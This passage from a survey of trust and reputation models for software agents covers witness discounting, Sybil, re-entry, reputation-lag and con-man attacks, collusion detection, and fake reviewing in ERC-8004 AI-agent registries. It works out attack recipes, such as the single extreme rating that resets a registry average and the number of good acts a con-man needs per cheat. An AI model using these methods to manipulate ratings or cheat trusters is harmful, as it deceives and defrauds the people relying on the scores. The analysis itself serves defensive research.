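where p and n are the successes and failures that each witness reports.

The models differ in how they set τ. In Travos (2006), the truster finds other providers that the witness rated about as highly as this one and checks how they performed when the truster dealt with them. If most of the providers that the witness praised performed badly, the truster gives little weight to further praise from that witness. The personalized model (2008) compares the witness's ratings with the truster's own ratings of the same providers, and also with the majority's. The comparison with the truster's own ratings counts for more as the number of providers that both the truster and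 the witness have rated grows. Once they have enough providers in common, the model ignores the majority.

Yu and Singh's *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management* (2003) describes an older and simpler method. Every witness starts with a weight of 1. After the truster has dealt with the provider and formed its own rating between 0 and 1, it updates each witness's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − |witness's rating − truster's rating| / 2).

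A witness loses more weight the further its rating is from what the provider deserved. A witness that gave 0.1 to a provider that deserved 0.9 keeps 60% of its weight, and after three such reports it has 22% left. A witness that was wrong by only 0.05 keeps 97.5%. Witnesses may report only what they have observed themselves, because a truster that also collects secondhand reports can count the same event several times.

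Yu and Singh tested the method on 100 simulated agents. Ten of them reversed their ratings, and another 20 overstated or understated theirs by at most about 0.1. After 5,000 rounds, the average weight of the agents that reversed their ratings had fallen to about 0.2. The average error in trusters' estimates fell from 0.31 to 0.17 over the same period, and was below 0.05 after 8,000 rounds. Asking six witnesses instead of one helped much less, reducing the error at 5,000 rounds only from 0.20 to 0.17.

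The agents needed a lot of experience to reach these results. One agent makes a query in each round, so 5,000 rounds give each agent about 50 queries. The witnesses also lied in the same way throughout and kept the same names. A liar whose weight had fallen to 0.2 could have reset it to 1 by opening a new account.

### The duopoly market

Zhang and colleagues tested models under attacks that the models' designers had not chosen. Their simulated market has 20 buyers and 20 sellers, and half of the sellers are dishonest. Two large sellers, one honest and one dishonest, together receive half of all purchases. The dishonest one recruits buyers to praise it and criticize its rival. Each buyer makes one purchase a day for 100 days. An honest buyer choosing between the two large sellers picks the one with the higher score under the model being tested.

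The liars use three strategies:

- **Constant lying:** they praise dishonest sellers and criticise honest ones from the start.
- **Camouflage:** they first rate the small sellers fairly to gain trust, and then lie about every seller.
- **Re-entry:** each liar posts one false rating a day and opens a new account the next day.

In the first three tests, six of the 20 buyers are liars. This favours the models, which typically work best when about 30% of buyers are dishonest. The other three tests repeat the same strategies with 14 liars and six honest buyers. These are Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many false identities to gain influence.

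A model's result in each test is

(honest seller's sales − dishonest seller's sales) / (honest buyers × 100 × 0.5),

where the sales are those of the two large sellers. A result of 1 means that honest buyers always chose the honest seller, and −1 means that they always chose the dishonest one. At 0.66 they chose the honest seller about 83% of the time. The table gives averages over 50 runs. Some results fall slightly outside the range because the number of purchases from the two large sellers varies by chance.

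| Attack | Beta with majority filter | iCLUB | Travos | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lying | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Camouflage | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Re-entry | −0.48 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Sybil, constant lying | −0.98 | −0.09 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Sybil, camouflage | −0.63 | 0.95 | −0.60 | 0.67 |
| Sybil, re-entry | −0.60 | −0.16 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

No model withstood all six attacks. The majority filter failed even against six liars when they kept changing their names. The honest seller led in total sales at first, but its dishonest rival had overtaken it by about day 45. By then the honest buyers had long records, so the filter dropped them easily, while accounts with a single rating passed.

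iCLUB's result of −0.09 under the basic Sybil attack hides large differences between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33. A buyer could judge one large seller from its own purchases but had to rely on the lying majority to judge the other. It therefore tended to stay with whichever seller it already knew, and that could be either one. Camouflage actually helped iCLUB, because buyers got to know the honest seller while the liars were still behaving well.

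The discounting models had a different problem. Early in a run, a truster has too little experience to distrust the liars strongly. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which it trusts each of the 14 liars at 0.4 and each of the six honest witnesses at 0.6, and every witness reports once on each seller. The liars' reports have a total weight of 5.6 and the honest reports 3.6. A good seller then scores

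(3.6 + 1) / (5.6 + 3.6 + 2) = 0.41,

and a bad seller scores (5.6 + 1) / 11.2 = 0.59. The truster is right about every witness and still chooses the wrong seller. With honest witnesses at 0.6, it would have to trust each liar at less than 0.26 to get the order right. At 0.1 for liars and 0.9 for honest witnesses, the good seller scores 0.73 and the bad one 0.27.

A truster can usually identify liars over time, because each liar builds up a record that the truster can check. In the Sybil attack with re-entry, no liar ever has a record, so Travos and the personalized model both fell to −1.00. The attack uses up to 1,400 accounts over the 100 days, which is easy only where accounts are almost free.

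### Combining the two defences

Zhang and colleagues then combined the models in pairs. If the filter came first, a discounting model weighted the remaining reports. If discounting came first, the truster discarded all reports from witnesses it trusted at less than 0.5 and filtered the rest.

| Order | Combination | Lowest of the six results | Sybil attack with re-entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter first | Beta filter, Travos | −1.01 | −0.59 |
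| Filter first | Beta filter, personalized | −0.96 | −0.58 |
| Filter first | iCLUB, Travos | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Filter first | iCLUB, personalized | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Discount first | Travos, beta filter | −0.57 | 0.98 |
| Discount first | Travos, iCLUB | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Discount first | Personalized, beta filter | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Discount first | Personalized, iCLUB | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Three of the four combinations that discount first did well against every attack. The weak-discounting example shows why. Slight distrust doesn't stop the 14 liars from outweighing the six honest reporters, but at 0.4 it puts all the liars below the cut-off, which excludes them. The six honest reports then count at full weight, so the good seller scores 7/8, or 0.88, and the bad one 1/8, or 0.13.

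The same cut-off explains the one failure, which was under the Sybil attack with camouflage. Travos scored most liars slightly above 0.5, so the cut-off did not remove them, and the majority filter then removed the honest witnesses. An attacker who knew the cut-off could try to stay just above it. A new account also starts at exactly 0.5, so the defence against re-entry works only if a single false rating pushes the account below 0.5.

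The market also made it easier for trusters to check witnesses' reports. Each honest buyer made about 50 purchases from the small sellers, or nearly three from each, and could compare the reports with its own experience. A truster that hires only a few times a year couldn't do this.

### Why camouflage is not the most harmful attack

Researchers who test models against changing strategies mostly use camouflage. In *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016) asked whether any strategy does more harm. They calculated how much a truster could learn from a witness's ratings, rather than simulating a market. If a provider is equally likely to be good or bad, a rating that is always true carries one bit of information, and so does one that is always false, because the truster can believe the opposite. A rating that is true half the time carries no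 information.

The most harmful liar therefore sometimes tells the truth. Suppose 30% of witnesses are honest. If the others always lie, ratings are true 30% of the time, and a truster that knows this does better by reversing them. If the liars tell the truth about 29% of the time, ratings are true half the time and are useless to the truster.

Camouflage, in which a witness rates honestly at first and lies later, does little harm to a truster that can check each rating afterwards. The honest ratings are useful, and the first lie exposes the witness. Suppose half of all witnesses are dishonest and each gives five ratings. By Wang and colleagues' formulas, the truster can learn 4 of the 5 possible bits under camouflage, no matter when the lying starts, which is the same amount as when the liars lie every time.

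Under the most harmful strategy, it learns only 1.5 bits. The liar tells the truth on its first rating with probability 48%. While it has not lied, this probability falls to 47%, 43%, 33% and finally zero over the following ratings. After its first lie, it chooses between truth and falsehood at random. It is therefore always at least as likely to lie as to tell the truth.

Attackers can make ratings worthless to a truster that can't check them if they make up half of the witnesses. If the truster can check ratings perfectly, attackers must make up at least three quarters of the witnesses when each witness gives two ratings, and at least 31 in 32 when each gives five.

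These limits describe an ideal truster that knows the attackers' strategy and their share of the witnesses. Actual models can do much worse, as Travos did when 14 liars used camouflage. Travos assumes that witnesses behave consistently, so the liars' early honesty kept counting in their favour after they began to lie. Testing a model only against camouflage may miss the more harmful mixed strategies.

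### Groups that praise one another

EigenTrust, a 2003 algorithm for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to witnesses who themselves have good reputations. An agent's reputation is the sum of the trust that others place in it, weighted by their own reputations:

rᵢ = Σ tᵢⱼ rⱼ,

where tᵢⱼ is agent j's trust in agent i, scaled so that the trust each agent gives out adds up to 1. Each reputation depends on all the others, so a computer has to solve the equations together. Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages in much the same way.

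Two colluding agents can exploit this by giving all their trust to each other, so any reputation that reaches them stays with them. EigenTrust limits the effect by reserving a fixed share of all reputation for agents that the operator already trusts. With a share of 15%, mutual praise still multiplies the reputation the pair gets from outside support by about 6.7 (1/0.15). With a share of 50%, it doubles that reputation. The operator also has to know some trustworthy agents in advance.

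Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024), in *Using Trust and Reputation for Detecting Groups of Colluded Agents*, address a further problem. When several separate groups collude, EigenTrust tends to confuse the colluders with honest agents that simply aren't very good, because both have low reputations. Their variant first looks for agents that rate each other alike. If two agents trust each other at a and b, their similarity is

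(a + b) / (2 × (0.1 + |a − b|)).

Two agents that rate each other at 0.9 have a similarity of 9. If one rates the other at 0.9 but is rated 0.1 in return, their similarity is only 0.56. The algorithm sorts agents into clusters by similarity and removes any cluster whose average reputation is at or below a cut-off. It then recalculates everyone's reputation and repeats the process until no such cluster remains.

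The repetition matters because colluding groups can support one another. In an example with eight agents and a cut-off of 0.11, one colluding pair has an average reputation of 0.06 and another has 0.12, partly because the first pair praises it. Once the algorithm removes the first pair, the second falls to 0.10 and is also removed. The two best agents rate each other at 0.9, but they stay because other agents trust them too.

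In a simulated network of 10,000 agents, a quarter of them colluding, 97% of the agents that the variant flagged were colluders, compared with 77% for an earlier version of EigenTrust by the same researchers. If both methods had expelled all 2,500 colluders, the earlier version would also have expelled about 750 honest agents and the variant about 80. The gap was wider when colluders were rarer, and the earlier version's figure fell as low as 15%. The variant took about 1,700 seconds to run, while the earlier version took just over 100.

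Cotronei and colleagues compared the method only with their own earlier method. An administrator also has to choose the cut-off. The simulated colluders closely match the pattern the method detects, because they praise one another and receive little trust from anyone else. A small group of honest specialists who mostly work together could show the same pattern.

### What happens in AI-agent registries

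ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, where AI agents can list themselves and collect ratings. The first registries opened on January 29, 2026. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
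| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents have a valid description that names at least one service, and naming a service doesn't prove that it works. Many of the rest are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents have no link to a description.

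A few reviewers write most of the ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers posted an average of 387 ratings each, and one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if their accounts received their first funds from the same source. This is indirect evidence, because unrelated people could have bought their first coins from the same company. But the largest of these groups also rated long lists of agents, repeating the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

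The ratings rarely come with evidence of a real job. Between 98.7% and 100% of them, depending on the blockchain, include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there normally use. The rules forbid owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so from a new account.

One extreme value can reset an agent's average. The registry accepts numbers up to 10³⁸ in either direction, and its summary function returns a plain mean. To move an agent with n ratings from an average of m to a target of τ, an attacker posts a single rating of

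(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought the average down to zero. An honest report can also distort the average, because the same field holds measurements such as revenue in dollars. If ten reviewers rate an agent at 80 and one report records revenue of $1,640, the unfiltered average is 222. The summary function can filter ratings by label, but reviewers use different scales even under the same label.

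Limiting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 would block the single extreme value, but most agents have so few ratings that a handful of false ones is enough to distort the average. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten false ratings of 100 to reach 90. Among ratings that appear to use this scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed one, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. At the median prices, the 1,400 ratings in the duopoly market's strongest attack would cost about $77 on Ethereum and $4 on Base, not counting the cost of setting up the accounts.

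Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values. An attacker needs about half of the ratings to control a median, so a median would stop a lone attacker from controlling a popular agent's score. But flagged reviewers wrote 96% of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain and 93% on Base, so they would still control the median for many agents.

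Other recommendations are for the registry to cap each reviewer's influence, treat accounts with the same source of funds as one reviewer, and require proof of payment or a completed task. Proof of payment would make lying more expensive, but it doesn't show that the two parties are independent. An owner with two accounts can pay one from the other and lose only the transaction fee.

The standard leaves these problems to whoever uses the data. Its summary function requires the user to list which reviewers to include, and its designers expected that services would emerge to rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. A truster using the registry in May 2026 therefore had to filter the data itself, which often left it with nothing to use.

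### Limiting what false identities can gain

Another approach tolerates some false identities but limits the money they can put at risk. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system in which each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to other agents. A buyer can pay a provider only if enough unused trust connects them, directly or through intermediaries.

Suppose honest agents have only two trust links to a cheat and its false identities, each worth 10. The cheat can create thousands of identities and declare unlimited trust among them, but every payment from an honest buyer must still pass over one of those two links. Honest buyers can therefore never have more than 20 in total at risk with the cheat at one time.

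A payment goes through four steps:

1. The buyer finds one or more chains of trust that together cover the amount.
2. The system checks the chains, makes the payment and reserves the same amount of trust on every link used.
3. If the buyer reports success, the system releases the reserved trust and adds the amount of the payment to the buyer's direct trust in the provider.
4. If the buyer reports failure, the reserved trust is gone for good. A neutral report, or none before the deadline, releases it without adding any.

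Zhang, Luo and Kate tested AgentValve's payment limit by adding up to 10,000 false identities to a network. They compared it with two simpler rules that base the limit on the number or total value of positive reports. Under those rules, a cheat with 10,000 identities could receive 10,000 times as much as with one, while AgentValve's limit didn't change. The result follows directly from the design, so it mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

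The limit applies to losses at any one time, so total losses over months can exceed it. A provider that does honest work earns more trust, which it can later abuse. If a buyer notices a fraud only after the deadline, the cheat keeps its trust and can use it again. Newcomers can buy initial trust from a few founding agents for a non-refundable fee equal to that amount of trust, so false identities can't get it for free.

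Dishonest buyers can also attack the system by paying through a chain of honest agents and then falsely reporting failure, which destroys the trust along the chain. AgentValve reduces the damage by limiting the length of chains. It also creates a link from a buyer to an honest provider only when the buyer pays that provider and reports success, and a later false report of failure uses up the trust on that link too. If chains have at most six links, the attack destroys trust between honest agents worth at most five times what dishonest buyers have paid to honest agents.

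When two agents already trust each other directly, approving a payment between them costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, roughly three times as much as an ordinary transfer of digital money. The bigger problem for now is that the system refuses many payments. Zhang, Luo and Kate built a trust network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between them. Only half went through, even with up to eight chains of trust per payment and up to ten links per chain. For 44 of the payments, the network didn't contain enough trust by any route. In a larger and denser artificial network, every payment went through with the same settings. Until a real market becomes that well connected, many honest providers will lose business because too few established agents have dealt with them.

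## Providers that behave well until cheating pays

A provider can exploit a reputation system even when every witness tells the truth, because the provider chooses when to cheat, on which orders and under which name. Kerr and Cohen tested five systems in 2009 against sellers that made these choices deliberately. Sellers that cheated at random earned about 60% of an honest seller's profit under the beta system and Travos. Sellers that cheated on every sale and kept changing their names earned between 229% and 5,573% of that profit, depending on the system.

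### Five systems in one market

The experiment used the market described earlier, in which buyers wait 14 days for the result of each purchase. The market has 1,000 products, most of them cheap. Each seller can supply at most ten of these but can advertise any of the 1,000. All sellers charge the same price for the same product, so buyers choose between sellers only on trust. Opening a new account is free.

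The five systems handle evidence differently:

- **Tran and Cohen's model (2004):** each buyer learns only from its own purchases.
- **The beta system (2002):** buyers pool everyone's reports.
- **Travos (2006):** a buyer relies on its own experience if it has enough, and otherwise adds other buyers' reports, weighted by how accurate those buyers have been.
- **Yu and Singh's model (2002):** a buyer also asks others only when its own experience is too thin. The model records how much the buyer doesn't know separately from its belief that a seller is honest or dishonest.
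- **Basic Trunits (2006):** the market operator gives each seller units of trust. Every sale locks up units in proportion to its price. The seller gets them back with a bonus if the buyer is satisfied and loses them if not, and a seller without enough units can't sell. Kerr and Cohen designed this system themselves.

The table shows the average cheater's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's.

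| Tactic | Tran and Cohen | Beta | Travos | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating at random on half of sales | 122% | 63% | 58% | 82% | 0% |
| Reputation lag | 139% | 59% | 74% | 270% | 101% |
| Value imbalance | 146% | 126% | 225% | 200% | 35% |
| Re-entry | 5,573% | 229% | 310% | 263% | 292% |
| Flooding the market with accounts | 332% | 307% | 318% | 492% | 521% |
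| Lag, value imbalance and re-entry together | 6,765% | 288% | 613% | 723% | 578% |

Much of this profit comes from the margin on a dishonest sale, which is four times the margin on an honest one. A seller that cheats on a share c of its sales by value therefore earns 1 + 3c times as much per dollar of sales as an honest seller. If it cheats on every sale, it needs a quarter of an honest seller's sales to make the same profit.

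### Cheating before the reports arrive

In the reputation lag attack, a seller trades honestly for 45 days, cheats for 15, then abandons its accounts and opens new ones. The first complaint arrives after 14 days, so the seller's score hardly changes during the cheating. Judging by the sales and profit figures, between 35% and 56% of these sellers' sales by value were dishonest, although they cheated for only a quarter of each cycle. They probably sold most at the end of the honest period, when their reputations were highest.

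The beta system and Travos resisted this attack better than Kerr and Cohen expected. The attack worked the first time, but by the next cycle buyers had found honest sellers with long records and preferred them to the cheats' new accounts. For example, an honest seller with 50 good sales has a beta score of 0.98, while a new account with 20 good sales scores 0.95, so buyers choose the honest seller whenever the two compete.

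These buyers were safe because they already knew a better provider, even though the system was no faster at detecting cheats. However, this protection puts honest newcomers at the same disadvantage as returning cheats, and it doesn't help buyers during the first wave of cheating. The table covers only the second half of each run, so it leaves out those early losses.

The other systems did worse. Under Tran and Cohen's model, each buyer has to find its own honest sellers, and turnover keeps removing the ones it has found. Basic Trunits gives every new account some free units, and the cheats opened new accounts every 60 days. Otherwise it should resist the attack, because a seller can't use the same units for two unfinished sales.

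Sirur and Muller (2019) later analysed the tactic mathematically in *The Reputation Lag Attack*. If old behaviour counts as much as new behaviour, the most harmful attacker does all its good work first, waits for the good reports to spread, and only then cheats. Sirur and Muller also prove that users always benefit from communicating more with each other. Finding the best plan for a given number of bad acts is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. But an attacker can do well without the best plan. Kerr and Cohen, for example, chose the 45 and 15 days arbitrarily and did not try to improve them.

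### Cheating on the large orders

In a value imbalance attack, a seller exploits a system that counts every sale equally by being honest on small sales and cheating on large ones. Suppose a seller earns a 25% margin on honest sales, completes 19 sales of $5 honestly, then takes payment for a $500 order and ships nothing. Its beta score is 20/22, or 0.91, and it has made $524, while an honest seller would have made $149 on the same orders. If the system counted each $5 as one outcome, the seller would have 19 successes and 100 failures, and its score would be 0.17.

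Kerr and Cohen's sellers were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, keeping the ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum. This was more profitable than honesty under all four of the systems that ignore the size of a sale when updating trust. Judging by the sales and profit figures, the sellers cheated on only about 15% to 19% of their sales by value there.

Basic Trunits limited these sellers to 35% of honest profit because sellers must risk more units on more expensive sales. But it has a weakness that Kerr and Cohen call surplus trust. A seller whose business isn't growing accumulates bonus units it doesn't need, and it can lose them by cheating without reducing its normal sales. If honest sales returned 10% more units than they locked up, such a seller could cheat on about one dollar in eleven of its sales indefinitely.

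Travos did much worse than the beta system here, even though the two calculate trust in nearly the same way. Kerr and Cohen suggest two reasons, both involving its precautions against lying witnesses. Travos discounts reports from unproven witnesses, which only delays good information when all the witnesses are honest. Also, once a buyer has enough experience with a seller, it stops listening to others, so if the seller then starts to cheat, each of its regular customers has to find out separately.

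### Leaving, and coming back under a new name

A seller that is about to leave the market no longer needs its reputation, so a bad score can't deter it from cheating. Kerr and Cohen call this the exit problem and say it affects most systems. They didn't test it separately, but every account in the lag attack ends with such an exit.

At a constant volume of sales, a seller earns as much from 14 days of cheating as from 56 days of honest trade, because its margin is four times as large. For a seller that can't return after being caught and doesn't know when it will leave, cheating loses money overall only if the seller would otherwise have stayed for more than 56 days. A seller that knows its last day gains by cheating for the final 14 days, however long it has been honest.

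In the re-entry attack, a seller opens an account, cheats from the start until the account is no longer useful, and then opens another. Under the beta system, these sellers sold only 57% as much by value as honest sellers, but they kept the whole price each time and so earned 229% as much profit. Under Tran and Cohen's model, their sales were 14 times those of honest sellers.

Re-entry succeeded even against the two systems that had withstood the lag attack. The cheats no longer had to supply any goods, so they could advertise all 1,000 products. The 250 honest sellers offered roughly five products each, so each product had a little over one honest offer on average, and the 250 cheats could add 250 more. A buyer with no information would almost never pick an honest offer.

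### Flooding the market

Kerr and Cohen came across this effect while running their experiments and believe nobody had described it before. They distinguish two uses of it.

In the first tactic, called proliferation, a seller offers the same goods through many accounts and delivers them honestly. When several sellers share the highest score, most systems pick one at random, so extra accounts raise a seller's chance of being picked. If two unknown sellers offer a product, each has a 50% chance of the sale, but if one of them uses nine accounts, its chance rises to 90%. Sellers using this tactic earned three to five times as much as honest sellers under all five systems. Their buyers lost nothing, but the tactic takes business away from honest competitors that use one account.

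The second use, called countermeasures, protects a cheat from competition. Suppose a buyer is looking for the one honest seller of a product and picks at random among unknown accounts. The cheat replaces each of its accounts as soon as the buyer exposes it. If the cheat keeps one account open at a time, the buyer makes one bad purchase on average before finding the honest seller. If the cheat keeps nine open, the average rises to nine. These bad purchases don't help the buyer narrow its search, because the accounts it has learned to avoid no longer exist.

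Knowing honest sellers protected buyers against the lag attack, but a flood of offers stops buyers from getting to know them. Pooling reports helps because every buyer can use what one buyer discovers, which is probably why re-entry was so much less profitable under the beta system than under Tran and Cohen's model. A market could also limit how many offers a new account may post, but a cheat who can open accounts for free would open more.

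### Attacking an unknown system

Keeping the scoring method secret doesn't protect a market from a seller that uses several tactics at once. No single tactic other than re-entry and flooding beat every system, but Kerr and Cohen describe sellers that run the lag, value imbalance and re-entry attacks at the same time through separate accounts. An account whose tactic fails gets no orders, which costs the seller nothing, while the accounts that succeed make money. The seller therefore doesn't need to know which system the market uses or choose between tactics.

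The combination earned more than any of its three parts under every system. Its profit ranged from 288% of honest profit under the beta system to 6,765% under Tran and Cohen's model. Kerr and Cohen left flooding with honest accounts out of the combination because it was so profitable that it would have hidden the effect of the others.

### How far the results reach

Each figure comes from a single run, although Kerr and Cohen report that results were very consistent across runs. The gaps between 59% and 63% in the table may therefore be due to chance, but a result of 229% or more is unlikely to be.

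Two thirds of the sellers in every run were cheats of some kind. Kerr and Cohen defend this mix by arguing that successful cheating attracts more of it, and that a system meant to protect people from cheats shouldn't fail when there are many of them. That is a reasonable design standard, but it doesn't show how the systems would perform in a market where 5% of sellers cheat. Honest sellers would be much easier to find there, so the profits from re-entry would probably be lower. Kerr and Cohen planned to test other mixes later. They also warn that although their experiments can prove that a system has a weakness, they can't prove that it is safe, because a better version of a failed attack might work.

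Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *DART*, object that because a market simulation has many settings, a successful attack may reflect the market and its rules more than the trust model. They also regard re-entry and flooding as failures to check identity, not to estimate trust. This distinction helps in deciding what to fix, because a better scoring formula won't stop a seller from opening 50 accounts. But the tactic clearly matters too. In the same market and under the same beta system, random cheats earned 63% of honest profit, while value-imbalance cheats earned 126% without changing their names.

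### The con-man attack

A provider can also cheat repeatedly under one name if it repairs its reputation each time. Salehi-Abari and White, in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* (2009), call this the con-man attack. The provider behaves well a fixed number of times, cheats once, and then repeats the cycle.

One example is a flour mill that supplies a bakery run by Carol. She orders 50 kg a day and doubles the order after ten good deliveries. The mill sends bad flour on the eleventh day. Carol notices and goes back to 50 kg, the mill delivers good flour for ten more days, and she doubles the order again. Ten of every eleven deliveries are good, but a sixth of the flour she pays for is bad, because the mill always cheats on the double order.

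The question for the con-man is how many good acts it must do for each bad one. Salehi-Abari and White, in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010), work this out for several models. The con-man picks a level of trust T and cheats whenever its score reaches it. Under the beta score, it has to do T/(1 − T) good acts after each bad one. The proof in their longer paper, *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, takes only a few steps:

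1. After t jobs, the provider's score is T. Since the score is (successes + 1)/(t + 2), successes + 1 must equal T(t + 2).
2. A bad act adds one job and no success, so the score falls to T(t + 2)/(t + 3).
3. After θ further good acts, the score is (T(t + 2) + θ)/(t + 3 + θ).
4. Setting this equal to T and simplifying gives θ(1 − T) = T, so θ = T/(1 − T).

The length of the record, t, cancels out, so a con-man that wants to stay at 0.8 needs four good acts for each bad one, whether it has done 20 jobs or 20,000. To stay at 0.95, it needs 19. It doesn't need to know anything about the system's settings.

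A provider that does four good jobs in five gets a beta score of 0.8, which correctly reflects its success rate. The harm comes from treating 0.8 as good enough and from letting the provider choose which job to spoil. Raising the required score reduces the gain from cheating but never removes it. With the margins in Kerr and Cohen's market and orders of equal size, a con-man at 0.8 earns 1.6 times as much per dollar of sales as an honest seller, and one at 0.95 earns 1.15 times as much. If the con-man at 0.95 saves its bad act for an order ten times the usual size, it earns about twice as much per dollar as the honest seller.

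### Models that give recent behaviour more weight

Many designers expect models that give recent acts more weight to cope better with con-men. Salehi-Abari and White tested two such models. Regret, a model from 2001, weights each outcome by its position in the record, so the hundredth counts twice as much as the fiftieth. FIRE reduces each rating's weight exponentially with age. Both models score providers from −1 to 1, with a good act worth 1 and a bad one −1.

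For Regret, the con-man never needs more than (1 + T)/(1 − T) good acts. For FIRE, it needs

θ = λ ln((2e^(1/λ) − 1 − T)/(1 − T)) − 1,

where λ sets how slowly old ratings fade. The table gives the results with λ = 8, which is close to FIRE's standard setting.

| Trust level the con-man maintains | Beta | Regret (at most) | FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 9.4 |
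| 0.95 | 19 | 39 | 13.8 |

Regret and the beta score have the same limit when put on the same scale. Regret looks about twice as strict only because its trust values run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. A Regret value of 0.8 corresponds to 0.9 on the beta score's scale, and the beta score also requires nine good acts at 0.9.

On the same scale, FIRE is more lenient than the beta score, since a con-man needs 5.8 good acts for each bad one under FIRE and nine under the beta score. FIRE's score falls further after a bad act, but the effect fades sooner. A shorter memory makes FIRE even more lenient. At a trust level of 0.8, the con-man needs 7.8 good acts when λ is 32 and 4.4 when λ is 4. A short memory helps a truster notice that a provider has changed permanently, but it also helps a con-man that cheats and then returns to good behaviour.

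An older model by Yu and Singh, from 2000, uses separate rates for gaining and losing trust. Consider the gap between a provider's trust and the maximum of 1. A good act closes a share a of that gap. A bad act divides the gap by 1 − b, where b is the size of the penalty. To undo one bad act, the con-man needs enough good acts to make (1 − a)^θ equal to 1 − b, so

θ = ln(1 − b)/ln(1 − a).

With a at 0.1 and b at 0.2, this is 2.1, or three good acts in practice. With a at 0.025 and b at 0.35, it is 17, which rounding in the exact calculation raises to 18. Harsher rates increase the number of good acts the con-man needs after each bad one, but that number doesn't grow as the con-man keeps cheating. A con-man that knows the rates, or does more good acts than necessary, can repeat the cycle forever.

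The 2009 simulations show the same pattern. Each pairs one truster with one con-man for 400 interactions. Yu and Singh's model ended up rating con-men as trustworthy if they did 20 or more good acts per bad one, even though the penalty (b = 0.5) was ten times the reward (a = 0.05). A con-man that did only five good acts per bad one settled at a score of 0.66 under Regret and moved between 0.56 and 0.73 under FIRE. The simulations test only the scores, not how much a con-man would earn in a competitive market, because the truster has no other provider to turn to.

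### Making trust harder to regain

Salehi-Abari and White base their remedy on a second bakery in the flour example, where Alice, unlike Carol, remembers how often the mill has cheated her. After the first bad delivery, she cuts her order to 40 kg, below the starting level, and requires twice as many good deliveries before she raises it. She cuts the starting order by another 10 kg after each further offence, and cancels the contract after five cycles.

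Their model, AER, does the same to Yu and Singh's two rates. After each bad act, it multiplies a by 1 − b, so trust grows more slowly. It also multiplies 1 − b by 1 − γ, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, so the next bad act lowers trust more. The provider can still regain trust, but each recovery takes longer than the last.

With a starting at 0.1, b at 0.2 and γ at 0.1, the formula for θ gives the following numbers of good acts.

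| Bad act | Good acts needed to make up for it under AER | Under the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | 3 |
| 2nd | 8 | 3 |
| 3rd | 15 | 3 |
| 4th | 30 | 3 |
| 5th | 66 | 3 |
| 6th | 159 | 3 |
| 8th | 1,214 | 3 |

Salehi-Abari and White prove that this number always rises, whatever the starting rates, so a con-man can't keep cheating at a fixed interval. In the 2009 simulations, an earlier version of AER gave low trust to every con-man tested, including one that did 40 good acts per bad one, but it took longer to identify those that cheated less often.

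### What AER costs an honest provider

AER treats accidental failures the same as deliberate ones. Salehi-Abari and White acknowledge that their framework ignores such noise and leave the problem to future work. The resulting loss can be calculated from their formulas.

An honest provider that fails every tenth job has the 90% success rate used earlier for a good provider. With the same settings as in the table, its trust peaks at 0.77, just before its third failure, and falls below zero at its sixth, on the 60th job. It would then need 125 successes in a row to get back to zero, and the chance of that at a 90% success rate is about two in a million. Under the original model, its trust would approach 1.

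A better provider keeps its trust longer but eventually loses it too. If every 20th job fails, trust stays above 0.8 from about the 16th job until the eighth failure, on the 160th job, when it drops to 0.47. Getting back to 0.8 would take 1,103 consecutive successes. AER in effect allows each provider a limited number of failures for life, so a busy provider reaches the limit sooner than a less busy one with the same success rate.

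The earlier version is somewhat gentler because it lets the rate of gaining trust recover through good behaviour, although the recovery slows as the penalty grows. The penalty never shrinks, so the effects of accidental failures still accumulate. A market could allow for an expected number of failures per 100 jobs and apply the harsher rates only to providers that exceed it. This would protect honest providers, but a con-man could then cheat up to the allowance.

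A truster that looks only at successes and failures can't do much better. An honest provider whose every 20th job fails has the same record as a con-man that cheats on every 20th job. The truster may be able to tell them apart by the size of the jobs that fail, since accidents should affect large and small orders at similar rates, while a con-man's failures will be mostly on large ones. It could keep a separate score for each price range, but each score would then be based on fewer outcomes.

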